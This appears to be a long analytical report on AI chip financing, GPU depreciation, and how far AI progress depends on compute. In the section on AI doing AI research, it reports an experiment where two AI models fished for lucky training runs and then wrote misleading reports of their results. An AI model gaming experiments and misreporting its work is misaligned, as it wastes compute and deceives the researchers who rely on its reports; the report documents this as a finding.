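Labs spend only some of their investors' money on Nvidia's chips. The rest goes to salaries and other companies' chips or stays unspent, so it doesn't follow that Nvidia financed a fifth of its own sales. In September, Anthropic had far more cash than Nvidia had ever invested in it, and customers' payments were covering its running costs. Nvidia's money may therefore have made almost no difference to how much computing Anthropic bought in 2026. Many labs could also have raised the same money elsewhere.

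The true share could also be higher than 20%. An investment by Nvidia may persuade others to invest, and Nvidia can support sales without buying a stake, through rental agreements and guarantees. Also, if a lab spends $10 billion of new funding on a year's rent, a cloud company might buy $30 billion of chips because it expects to collect rent for several more years.

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions:

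| Effect of the $58.1 billion | Sales that depended on it | Share of nine-month revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of it paid for chips that customers could not otherwise have bought | $15 billion | 5% |
| All of it did | $58 billion | 20% |
| All of it did, and each dollar brought in another from outside investors | $116 billion | 40% |

The $116 billion in the last row is hard to believe. Nvidia sold $120 billion to data-centre customers other than hyperscalers in those nine months. Almost all of those sales would have had to depend on Nvidia's share purchases, unless hyperscalers bought a great deal for labs that relied on the purchases. Many of the sales went to industrial companies and other businesses that probably had no help from Nvidia.

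It seems more plausible that sellers finance 5–25% of the demand for chips in 2026. The lower half of that range is more likely because much of the money went to labs that other investors were also eager to fund. This is a judgement based on incomplete figures. Nvidia could narrow the range by publishing its sales to companies it owns shares in, including sales that reach them through cloud companies.

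Nvidia would have lost less than this if it had withdrawn its support during the 2026 shortage, because other buyers would have taken many of the chips. Other buyers would take fewer once supply caught up with demand.

The amount at stake is also likely to grow. Kress expected labs that rely on Nvidia's support to provide about a quarter of its business in the following financial year. Huang, then the chief executive, forecast 70% growth for that year, which would bring revenue to around $720 billion and the labs' share to about $180 billion. If the labs bought a third less without Nvidia's help, and no other buyer took the chips, Nvidia would lose $60 billion of sales, or about 8% of its revenue. It could lose much more if its withdrawal prompted the labs' other investors to leave too.

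## How long an AI chip keeps its value

Cloud companies' profits, neoclouds' loans and Nvidia's guarantees all depend on how long a chip earns money. A chip rented out at a given price can look profitable if its owner expects to use it for six years, but loss-making if the owner expects to use it for three.

### One chip's accounts

*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) uses $40,000 as the cost of an Nvidia H100 bought in late 2023, including the chip's share of the server and network. Suppose the owner rents it out for 70% of the hours in a year at $2.50 an hour, taking in about $15,300. Power and data-centre space cost $0.40 an hour whether or not anyone rents the chip, or about $3,500 a year, which leaves the owner about $11,800.

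Over six years, depreciation is $6,667 a year and the owner reports a profit of about $5,200. Over three years, it is $13,333 a year and the owner reports a loss of about $1,500, even though the cash is the same.

Rents usually fall as a chip ages, so the cash it brings in each year is:

> first-year rental income × (1 – yearly fall in rent)^(years since the first) – running costs

| Yearly fall in rent | Payback if rented 70% of the time | Payback if rented 90% of the time |
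|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 4.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 20% | Never; recovers $36,100 | 3.4 years |
| 30% | Never; recovers $25,000 | Never; recovers $37,200 |

"Never" means the rent drops below the running costs before the owner recovers the $40,000. The table leaves out interest and any money from selling the chip.

When a chip is bought matters as much as how fast it loses value. H100s rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, and by Zeoli's figures one bought soon afterwards paid for itself in about 17 months. By October 2025, one-year contracts had fallen to $1.70 an hour. Someone who paid $40,000 for an H100 then and rented it out 70% of the time would need almost six years to recover the money, even if the rent never fell again.

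### Breakdowns, obsolescence and falling rents

Chips seldom break. Zeoli cites records from Delta, a US research supercomputer, whose operators replaced 0.36% of its A100s (the generation before the H100) and 0.82% of its H100s a year. The H100 rate is based on only 146 days of records. The 9% annual failure rate often cited in this debate comes from a Meta report that counted interruptions to a training run, many of which needed only a restart.

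A working chip becomes obsolete when newer ones do the same job for much less, or when software stops supporting it. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from the latest version of its programming software in August 2025, eight years after the chip's launch. By March 2026, V100s sold for $60 each in bulk, 99.4% below their original price, according to *DumpsterCluster* (2026). The paper describes buying some and using them to run a language model with 70 billion parameters, so a chip can still be useful after losing nearly all its resale value.

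Most chips lose market value long before they reach that point. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) defines economic depreciation as the rate at which an asset's rental value falls with age. The A100's rental value has fallen about 18% a year. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour to rent one in 2020, and by September 2026 the price was $1.02–1.58, still about three times what the chip costs to run.

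### When electricity is scarce

Electricity accounts for only about five cents of an A100's hourly running cost, so a higher power price would hardly matter. A shortage of grid connections matters more, because an old chip may use power that could run a better one.

On 7 September 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and the newer B200 for $6.75 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). An H100 draws up to about 700 watts and a B200 about 1,000. Ignoring cooling and other equipment, one megawatt can therefore run about 1,430 H100s, which earn $4,690 an hour, or 1,000 B200s, which earn $6,750. If customers rent the chips 70% of the time, switching to B200s brings in an extra $12.7 million a year. But 1,000 B200s cost around $75 million, so the switch would take almost six years to pay off, not counting money from selling the H100s.

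If the H100's rent fell to $1 while the B200's stayed the same, replacing H100s with B200s would pay off in a little over two years. The owner would then have good reason to remove H100s that still covered their running costs.

In 2026, scarcity mostly raised the value of older chips. Companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newest chips rented H100s instead, and H100 rental prices rose by 22% in the month to 7 September. The neocloud CoreWeave signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, nine years after the chip's release. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes this partly to limited power and older data centres. A building without the power supply or cooling for the newest racks may have no better use than running old chips.

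### The periods companies use

Cloud companies depreciated servers over three or four years in the late 2010s, and the three largest had all moved to six years by 2024, according to SiliconANGLE. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists the depreciation periods in their latest annual reports. None of the companies reports GPUs separately from other servers.

| Company | Period for servers | Latest change | Effect |
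|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five to six years | Some servers cut from six to five in January 2025 | $1.4 billion more depreciation in 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most servers raised to 5.5 in January 2025 | $2.92 billion less depreciation in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None reported for 2025 | – |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None reported for the year to June 2026 | – |
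| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five in January 2023 | $20 million less in expenses in 2023 |

Amazon (2026) attributed its cut to "the increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. Behind the Balance Sheet reports that Amazon had also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. Meta raised its estimate on the same day, but it had started from a shorter period, so the two companies ended up only half a year apart.

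### Burry's criticism

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, accused the big cloud companies of inflating their profits by spreading the cost of their chips over too many years. He called this a common kind of fraud. He thought the chips would be worth using for two or three years, in line with how often Nvidia replaces its products. He estimated that spreading the cost over that time would reduce reported earnings by more than $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to the National Law Review.

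An investor named Jarc went further, telling Fortune (2025) that a GPU's economic life was closer to one or two years because Nvidia had begun to release new chips every year. He also argued that older chips were heavily used only because a few companies were subsidising the price of AI with investors' money.

Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they have found that the chips last that long. Nvidia's finance chief said that A100s were still fully used, and Alphabet's head of infrastructure said the same of Alphabet's own seven- and eight-year-old AI chips.

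Burry answered, in a passage quoted by Webull, that "just because something is used does not mean it is profitable." He compared old chips to the planes that airlines keep for the Thanksgiving rush, which earn little and aren't worth much. He said he was more concerned about newer chips, which he expected to become obsolete between 2026 and 2028.

### What prices in 2026 show

The A100 rents for well above its running cost, so Burry's comparison with old planes does not fit it well. A second-hand A100 sold for about $1,900 in March 2026, nearly six years after the chip's release, according to *DumpsterCluster*. That was 16% of its original price, while a company depreciating it over six years would have valued it at about 3%.

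Demand for A100s grew during 2026. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that customers were renting 90% of the A100s on offer in September, up from 74% in March, even though the number on offer had grown by 13%. Producing text with one open-weight model cost less than half as much on an A100 as on an H100. These findings support the argument that owners can move old chips to less demanding work, though they come from a company that sells data on chip rents.

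The H100's history is more mixed. Its rental price fell by more than half between the summer of 2023 and early 2025, as critics would have expected, but one-year contracts then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October 2026, renters paid an average of $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026), so advertised prices are a poor guide to what owners earn.

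SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the recovery to demand for Claude and open models, and to labs raising more money. Jarc was therefore partly right that investors' money supports the rent on old chips. Without that money, rents would probably fall for chips of every age.

It is too early to tell whether Burry was right about the chips that worried him most. Ornn's estimates of long-term contract prices imply that a B200 will rent for about 31% of its present rental price in its fourth and fifth years under contract. Based on September's rent, that would be about $2.10 an hour, which is several times the running cost in the example above but much less than the owner earns at first.

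The evidence so far favours a working life of six years or more over Burry's two or three. But Zeoli makes a good case that current profits are still overstated, because companies charge the same depreciation every year although a chip earns most of its money early. The H100 in his example brings in $32,500 in its first year and about $12,000 in its sixth, but the depreciation charge is $6,667 in both years.

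In a fleet that is growing by 50% a year, most chips are in their most profitable years. Zeoli calculates that depreciation equals 31% of such a fleet's cash after running costs, compared with 40% if the fleet stops growing. A cloud company's margin would therefore shrink by about nine percentage points if it stopped expanding, even with correct estimates of how long its chips last.

### Loans secured on chips

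When a neocloud borrows against its chips, the lender can take and sell them if the neocloud fails to pay. Zeoli reports that these loans usually run for three to five years and end before the customer's contract does. Lenders therefore rely mainly on the customer's payments, with the chips as a backup. Some also have a residual value guarantee from the chip maker.

Suppose a neocloud called Aspen buys $1 billion of chips. It borrows $800 million at 10% interest and repays $200 million of the principal each year. A customer pays Aspen $350 million a year, and running costs are $50 million a year. In the third year Aspen repays $200 million and pays $40 million of interest, which leaves it $60 million.

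If the customer leaves after two years and the next one pays 30% less, Aspen has $195 million after running costs and is $45 million short. Whether it can repay the $400 million it still owes then depends on the chips' resale price. If they would sell for $500 million, Aspen can probably find a new loan, or sell the chips and repay the lender in full. If they would sell for only $300 million, few lenders would refinance the debt, and the existing lender loses about $100 million if it has to sell the chips.

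Aspen could therefore go bankrupt while its chips earned almost five times what they cost to run. A buyer who paid $300 million for the chips would recover the money in about 18 months at the new, lower rent. But if several neoclouds failed at once, many used chips would go on the market, which would lower resale prices and make loans to other neoclouds riskier.

*DumpsterCluster* found that chips lose value faster as they age. That pattern helps a lender whose loan ends after four years, but not much if rents collapse in the second year, when the neocloud still owes most of the money.

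Lichtenberg reports that by October 2026 companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt that year for advanced computing, about five times the total for 2023. Companies with large profits from other businesses owe much of this debt, and most of it is not secured on chips. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier debt that developers take on to build data centres.

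### Buildings and power connections

Amazon depreciates buildings over periods of up to 40 years, according to its accounts on edgar.tools, a site that republishes company filings. In July 2026, Microsoft extended its period for data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years, CFO Dive reports. That cuts the yearly charge on a $1 billion building from $67 million to $40 million.

A building with a power connection can house several generations of chips. During an electricity shortage, the connection may even gain value while the chips lose it. But new racks may need more power and different cooling, so a building meant to last 40 years could need expensive work long before it reaches that age.

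These long-lived assets are the smaller part of what cloud companies buy. Two-thirds of Microsoft's $41 billion of capital spending between April and June 2026 went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). At Alphabet, servers and network equipment make up about 60% of technical infrastructure. Railways and steel mills, which critics often compare with data centres, lasted for 40 years or more (Fortune, 2026).

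### The cost of standing still

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720–740 billion on capital equipment in 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). If 60% of that goes on servers and networks, as it does at Alphabet, the four companies will spend about $440 billion on them. The cost of replacing that equipment depends on how long it lasts and how quickly the cost of doing the same work on new chips falls.

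| Working life | Share replaced each year | Yearly cost at 2026 prices | Yearly cost if the same computing gets 18% cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 33% | $147 billion | $81 billion |
| Six years | 17% | $73 billion | $22 billion |
| Eight years | 12.5% | $55 billion | $11 billion |

The last column assumes that the price of new computing falls as fast as the A100's rent did, which may not happen while chips are scarce. A longer life saves so much because owners replace fewer chips each year and buy the replacements later, when they should be cheaper.

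The stock of AI chips probably needs replacing about every six to eight years. Google and Microsoft retired earlier generations of Nvidia chips after seven to nine years, and many A100s are on course to last as long. A slump would not necessarily make owners retire chips sooner. An H100 costs $0.40 an hour to run, so its rent could fall by about 85% from October's $2.74 an hour before its owner would do better to switch it off, unless the owner needed the power for a newer chip.

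Few chips will need replacing soon, because most are new. In a fleet that has been growing by 50% a year, about 61% of the chips are two years old or younger. Most of the chips from the large purchases of 2025 and 2026 would need replacing in the early 2030s. A lab that wants to match its competitors can't wait that long to buy better chips, but it can keep using its old ones for less demanding work.

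## How far AI progress depends on buying more chips

AI chips last for six years or more, so if purchases slowed, labs could keep training models on the chips already in data centres. Whether those models would keep improving at the recent pace depends on how much of the recent improvement came from extra compute, and on how far better methods can replace it.

A lab with more compute can train a larger model on more text and run more experiments, which helps it find good methods sooner. It can also let a trained model reason at length before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance as much as using about ten times more compute in basic training, though each answer became more expensive.

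More compute also lets a lab run more agents at once. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory to estimate that two years' production of chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. A shortage of chips for agents would limit how much work AI does, but the main concern here is how a shortage for training and experiments would limit the quality of the next model.

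### Scaling laws

Researchers measure a language model's basic ability by its loss, which is lower the better the model predicts text it hasn't seen. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the compute used. With numbers from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on small models, it is:

> loss = 1.9 + a × C^(–0.093)

C is the training compute and *a* is a constant that depends on the units. The 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 2.9:

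| Training compute | Loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.90 | – |
| 10× | 2.71 | 0.19 |
| 100× | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| 1,000× | 2.43 | 0.13 |

If the first run costs $10 million, the first improvement costs an extra $90 million, and the last costs an extra $9 billion for a smaller gain.

With an exponent of 0.093, halving the part of the loss that compute can remove takes about 1,700 times more compute. An earlier study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which used different data, found an exponent of 0.154, which would reduce that to about 90 times. Loss is also only a rough guide to usefulness, because a small improvement in prediction may allow a model to finish a long task without a fatal mistake.

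### Effective compute

Better methods let a lab reach the same loss with less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Researchers combine the two:

> effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a lab's physical compute grows fourfold a year and its efficiency threefold, so its effective compute grows 12-fold. If the growth rate of physical compute then halves, physical compute doubles each year, taking two years to quadruple instead of one.

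| | Physical compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time to repeat three years of the old progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4× | 3× | 12× | 3 years |
| Chip growth halves, efficiency grows as before | 2× | 3× | 6× | 4.2 years |
| Efficiency growth halves too | 2× | 1.7× | 3.5× | 6 years |

The slowdown delays the lab by a little over a year if efficiency gains don't depend on chips, and by three years if those gains slow too. They could slow because researchers test new methods by training models, which takes chips.

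### Where the efficiency gains came from

According to an influential 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

Researchers removed improvements from a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, to see how much more compute it then needed. They also compared it with an LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced. Together, the improvements they tested, including the change of design, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so combining gains from individual papers can exaggerate progress. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test, the total reduction at this small scale was a factor of about 76.

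The Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM widened as the models grew. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352.

Gundlach and colleagues then included a factor of 3.7 for dividing compute better between model size and training data, and 2.6 for improvements that help equally at any scale. The combined factor is about 3,360, roughly a seventh of the earlier estimate. Measured in doublings, 88% of it comes from the change of design and the better division of compute, which both help more at large scale.

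On this evidence, someone training models on a tiny budget gained much less from a decade of research. At the smallest budgets, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for hardware, would give over ten years. Labs without many chips may also struggle to find methods that help only at large scale, because these methods can look unimpressive in small tests.

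The researchers extrapolated a long way to reach the 352 figure. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the 2023 budgets were far larger than those of their experiments, so a small error in the measured trend would change the figure a lot. They also ran no experiments on training data, and their study stops before reasoning models. Patel (the podcaster who interviewed Amodei) and his co-author Han argued in September 2026 that progress in basic training now comes mostly from data. If so, the older history may be a poor guide to current progress.

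*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large scale but offers another possible reason. It uses an extreme case:

> capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If the quality of a lab's algorithms (A) is 100 and its training compute (T) is 50, capability is 2,500. Doubling A changes nothing, because the lab lacks the compute to use the better algorithms, while doubling T raises capability to 10,000. A lab in this position would need more chips before better algorithms helped.

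But researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large amounts of compute *because* their supply kept growing. In a long shortage, they would have good reason to look for methods that work well with a fixed amount, and might find some. The history of language models can't settle this, since leading labs have never had to work for years with the same amount of compute.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

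A lab short of chips could hire more researchers, who might choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input can replace another. If the elasticity is zero, chips and researchers are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If it is above one, a lab can make up for a fixed supply of either input by adding enough of the other.

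Suppose a lab increases its research labour a hundredfold without adding chips, and the two inputs start with equal weight:

| Elasticity | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | About 35-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | Just under 2-fold |
| 0 | None |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more a lab shifted towards compute in response, the more easily it could presumably replace researchers with compute.

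Two ways of measuring research compute gave opposite answers. Measuring it by raw processing power gave an elasticity of 2.58. The second measure assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper, and the estimated elasticity was –0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

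The data are too weak to choose between the two answers, with only 27 observations, one for each lab in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute at most labs, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu later made a very different estimate for the same company and year, that final training runs took less than a tenth of all research compute. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity, but a change in the ratio over the years could. This is especially a problem for the second answer, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments a lab had the compute to run never changed.

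The true value is probably somewhere between the two. Labs learn a lot from small experiments, or they would not run so many. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, small experiments are worst at revealing the inventions that matter most. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that new experiments would help most. For example, an experiment could give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare what they discover.

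### A forecast with slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures capability by "time horizon", a measure used by METR, a research group that tests AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the time a person would need for a software task that the agent completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

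In their model, chips contribute to progress directly through training and indirectly through experiments. They describe the indirect part with a standard economic formula for research:

> growth rate of efficiency ∝ (compute for experiments)^λ ÷ efficiency^β

Here λ and β are positive constants. Dividing by efficiency reflects the idea that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Efficiency can therefore grow at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing too.

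If that compute stopped growing, efficiency would still improve, but more and more slowly. For example, if efficiency had been tripling each year and β is 1, three years with the same chips would raise it by a factor of 4.3 instead of 27.

Whitfill and colleagues conclude that, with both effects included, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which would then double every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from one-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks takes five doublings, so it would take just under six years instead of just under three.

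Two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, provide a check on one part of the model, because the members of each family differ in compute but share the same methods. Within each family, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the model requires, over about four orders of magnitude, although the largest models did slightly worse than the trend. This is evidence for a direct effect of training compute, but it doesn't test the more disputed claim that efficiency depends on chips.

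One forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI agents reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the old trend continued. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

These delays are closer to a worst case than a central estimate. The main version of the model assumes that only compute limits research, so extra researchers, human or AI, can't make up for missing chips. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the formula, slower compute growth delays progress less, as long as the number of researchers keeps growing. OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since 2025. Compute and the time horizon both grew steadily for years, so the historical trends alone can't show how much of the progress compute caused.

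### Compute and capabilities since 2023

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations.

Capabilities improved faster over the same period. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the best models without long reasoning gained about 6 points a year. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, higher than expected from the earlier trend (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

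So progress does not simply follow chip sales from year to year, but the leading labs experienced little of the slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's total, and that training compute for the best language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Reasoning models also gave labs a new way to use chips to improve answers.

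A lab's compute can grow faster than the industry's only if the lab takes a larger share of the chips. If a lab had a tenth of the world's compute and increased it fourfold a year while the world's total grew 2.5-fold, it would need every chip in the world within five years. Its growth would have to slow towards the industry's rate well before then.

In the year to mid-2026, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Each unit of raw compute therefore supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Epoch AI attributes this largely to newer chips and expects the pace to slow. Labs got much of the gain by buying hardware, and an increase in how much work agents can do is weak evidence of how good the best model is.

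If chip sales stopped growing, labs would still have more compute every year, but they would notice the slowdown within a year. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up about 60% of all the computing power in use. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and bought 60 of them this year. If it buys another 60 in each of the next two years, the total rises to 160 and then to 220. Annual growth falls from 2.5-fold to 1.6-fold and then to about 1.4-fold, ignoring the few old chips that owners retire.

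### Chinese labs

China offers a partial test of how far AI can progress with fewer chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

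Chinese models are nevertheless only months behind. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI had passed that score a little over four months earlier, in early March. The margin of error is about 2.5 points either way, or roughly two months of progress. On tests of hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, also Chinese, six to seven months behind the leaders.

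Labs with less compute are closer to the leaders than they would be if capability depended on compute alone. The best labs' training runs are growing fivefold a year, so in that case a lab with a seventh of the compute would be over a year behind. MiniMax and Z.ai, whose research budgets are a few per cent the size of OpenAI's, would be about two years behind. In February 2026, both released models that scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, which was then ten months old.

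Followers can catch up partly because they can skip much of the leaders' research by reading what others publish and seeing which products succeed. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) assumes that improvements in chips and algorithms benefit every developer, so in its framework models trained on modest budgets eventually catch up. It adds that followers could fall behind if leading labs kept more of their methods and data secret.

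Chinese labs' shortage of chips is also hard to measure. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Chinese labs may also rent chips in other countries.

Chinese labs had less compute, but they could learn from the results of labs elsewhere that had plenty. If a long worldwide shortage hit every lab at once, each would have to make its own discoveries with fewer experiments. China's record is therefore good evidence that existing abilities would keep getting cheaper and spreading to smaller labs, but weak evidence about how quickly new abilities would appear.

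### Anthropic's delayed training run

In November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks, which superficially resembles a small chip shortage. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Its model estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later, about 6% of the six weeks.

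An effect this small is plausible because Anthropic did not give up any chips. Its smaller-scale research continued, and it could put the rest of the capacity to other uses. Its competitors did not have to stop either. If Anthropic's compute kept growing at the same rate as its spending, about fourfold a year, it would have roughly 17% more after six weeks. It could use the extra compute to finish the delayed run sooner or train a better model.

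In a shortage, that extra compute would never arrive. Experiments and big training runs would both slow down at every lab. The loss would also build up, because a method that nobody discovers this year can't help with next year's research. Multiplying the AI Futures Project's estimate to cover a two-year shortage would therefore give a figure much too low. The estimate also comes from a model and was made before the delayed run began.

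### AI that does AI research

If AI could do the work of top researchers, a lab could in effect hire millions of them. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that discovered algorithms cutting a language model's training time by 1%. The gain is small, but each improvement can help produce the next. The larger hope, or fear, is a "software-only" intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on the same chips.

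Whether AI progress can accelerate with a fixed supply of chips depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers. If it is above one, enough AI researchers can make up for the fixed supply, and progress can accelerate as long as new ideas don't become too hard to find. If it is below one, a shortage of experiments soon limits research, however many researchers there are. Progress would then accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

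In October 2026, Owen and Bye tested whether AI could already make this kind of discovery in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, with no internet access, and asked them to invent a better way to train a model after its basic training. The standard to match was a method human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen their paper.

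Neither model came close to matching the paper's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but made training much slower. After correcting for the slowdown, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and Sol seems to have got there by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one gave a good result by chance, and then wrote misleading reports. In its notes, Fable 5 described the repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

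This matters for chips as well as honesty, because a researcher who wastes experiments uses up scarce compute, and somebody then has to spend time, and perhaps more compute, checking the results. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still failed to match it fully, so part of the difficulty was in carrying out an idea, not only in having one. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies.

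The experiment covered one discovery and very few models, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. Change can be fast in fields such as mathematics, where an idea needs little or no experimental hardware. The share of new mathematics papers that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI. An AI that reasons well enough to advance mathematics may also become good at choosing which experiments to run, which would reduce the number of chips needed for each discovery.

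People could also remain a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, including some that only people can do. If those human tasks take up 10% of a project's time, making the AI's share of the work a thousand times faster would speed up the whole project by less than ten times. To speed it up further, AI would have to take over some of the remaining human tasks. The model keeps the number of chips fixed but deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether those shortages would stop the process first.

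AI systems that do research also need chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers a lab can run equals its effective compute for inference divided by the compute each one needs. Doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the number that can run on the same hardware, but until then, every extra AI researcher uses chips that could have served customers or run experiments. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month, so for now automating research is adding to OpenAI's demand for chips.

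## What would continue if funding shrank

AI funding could shrink because investors stop buying shares in labs, lenders stop financing data centres, or customers spend less on AI. Any one of these could easily set off the others, but each would hit different companies first.

### If investors stop buying lab shares

Labs that spend more than they earn would run short first. A start-up without a product has only the money from its last funding round. OpenAI is far bigger, but in the third quarter of 2026 it would have had to cut its costs by about half to cover them from sales. The $122 billion it raised in March would cover less than three years of losses at that rate, and it plans to spend faster. Anthropic could last much longer because its operations bring in cash. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab get their money from their parent companies.

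If Larch, the imaginary lab that needed $65 million of outside money in a year, couldn't raise any, it could save $20 million by not buying servers. Serving fewer customers would increase the shortfall, because serving them costs $40 million and brings in $100 million. Most of the remaining $45 million would have to come from the $70 million it spends on training and experiments.

But Larch is also contracted to pay for about $70 million of compute a year. Its customers use $40 million of that, and Larch would save nothing by switching off the other $30 million. It would presumably keep using that compute for research and save the last $5 million by cutting staff or marketing.

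Research would therefore shrink most, though long contracts would protect some of it for as long as the lab could pay. Construction would slow later. A lab short of money would sign no new leases, and lenders would worry more about the data centres it had already promised to rent.

### If lenders stop financing data centres

Developers with half-finished buildings would run short of cash first, along with neoclouds that have loans to refinance. A developer pays for land, steel and electrical equipment long before a tenant pays any rent. Developers would probably cancel projects with no tenant or power connection first, and those leased to a hyperscaler last.

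The hyperscalers could keep building, though more slowly than they planned. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had sold $296 billion of bonds in 2026 by early November, equal to 36% of their capital spending for the year, according to Goldman Sachs figures that Wallstreetcn reported. That implies capital spending of about $820 billion. In the third quarter, their combined capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations, as Epoch AI had predicted in June. Goldman thinks they sold some of the bonds early in case investors became less willing to lend in 2027.

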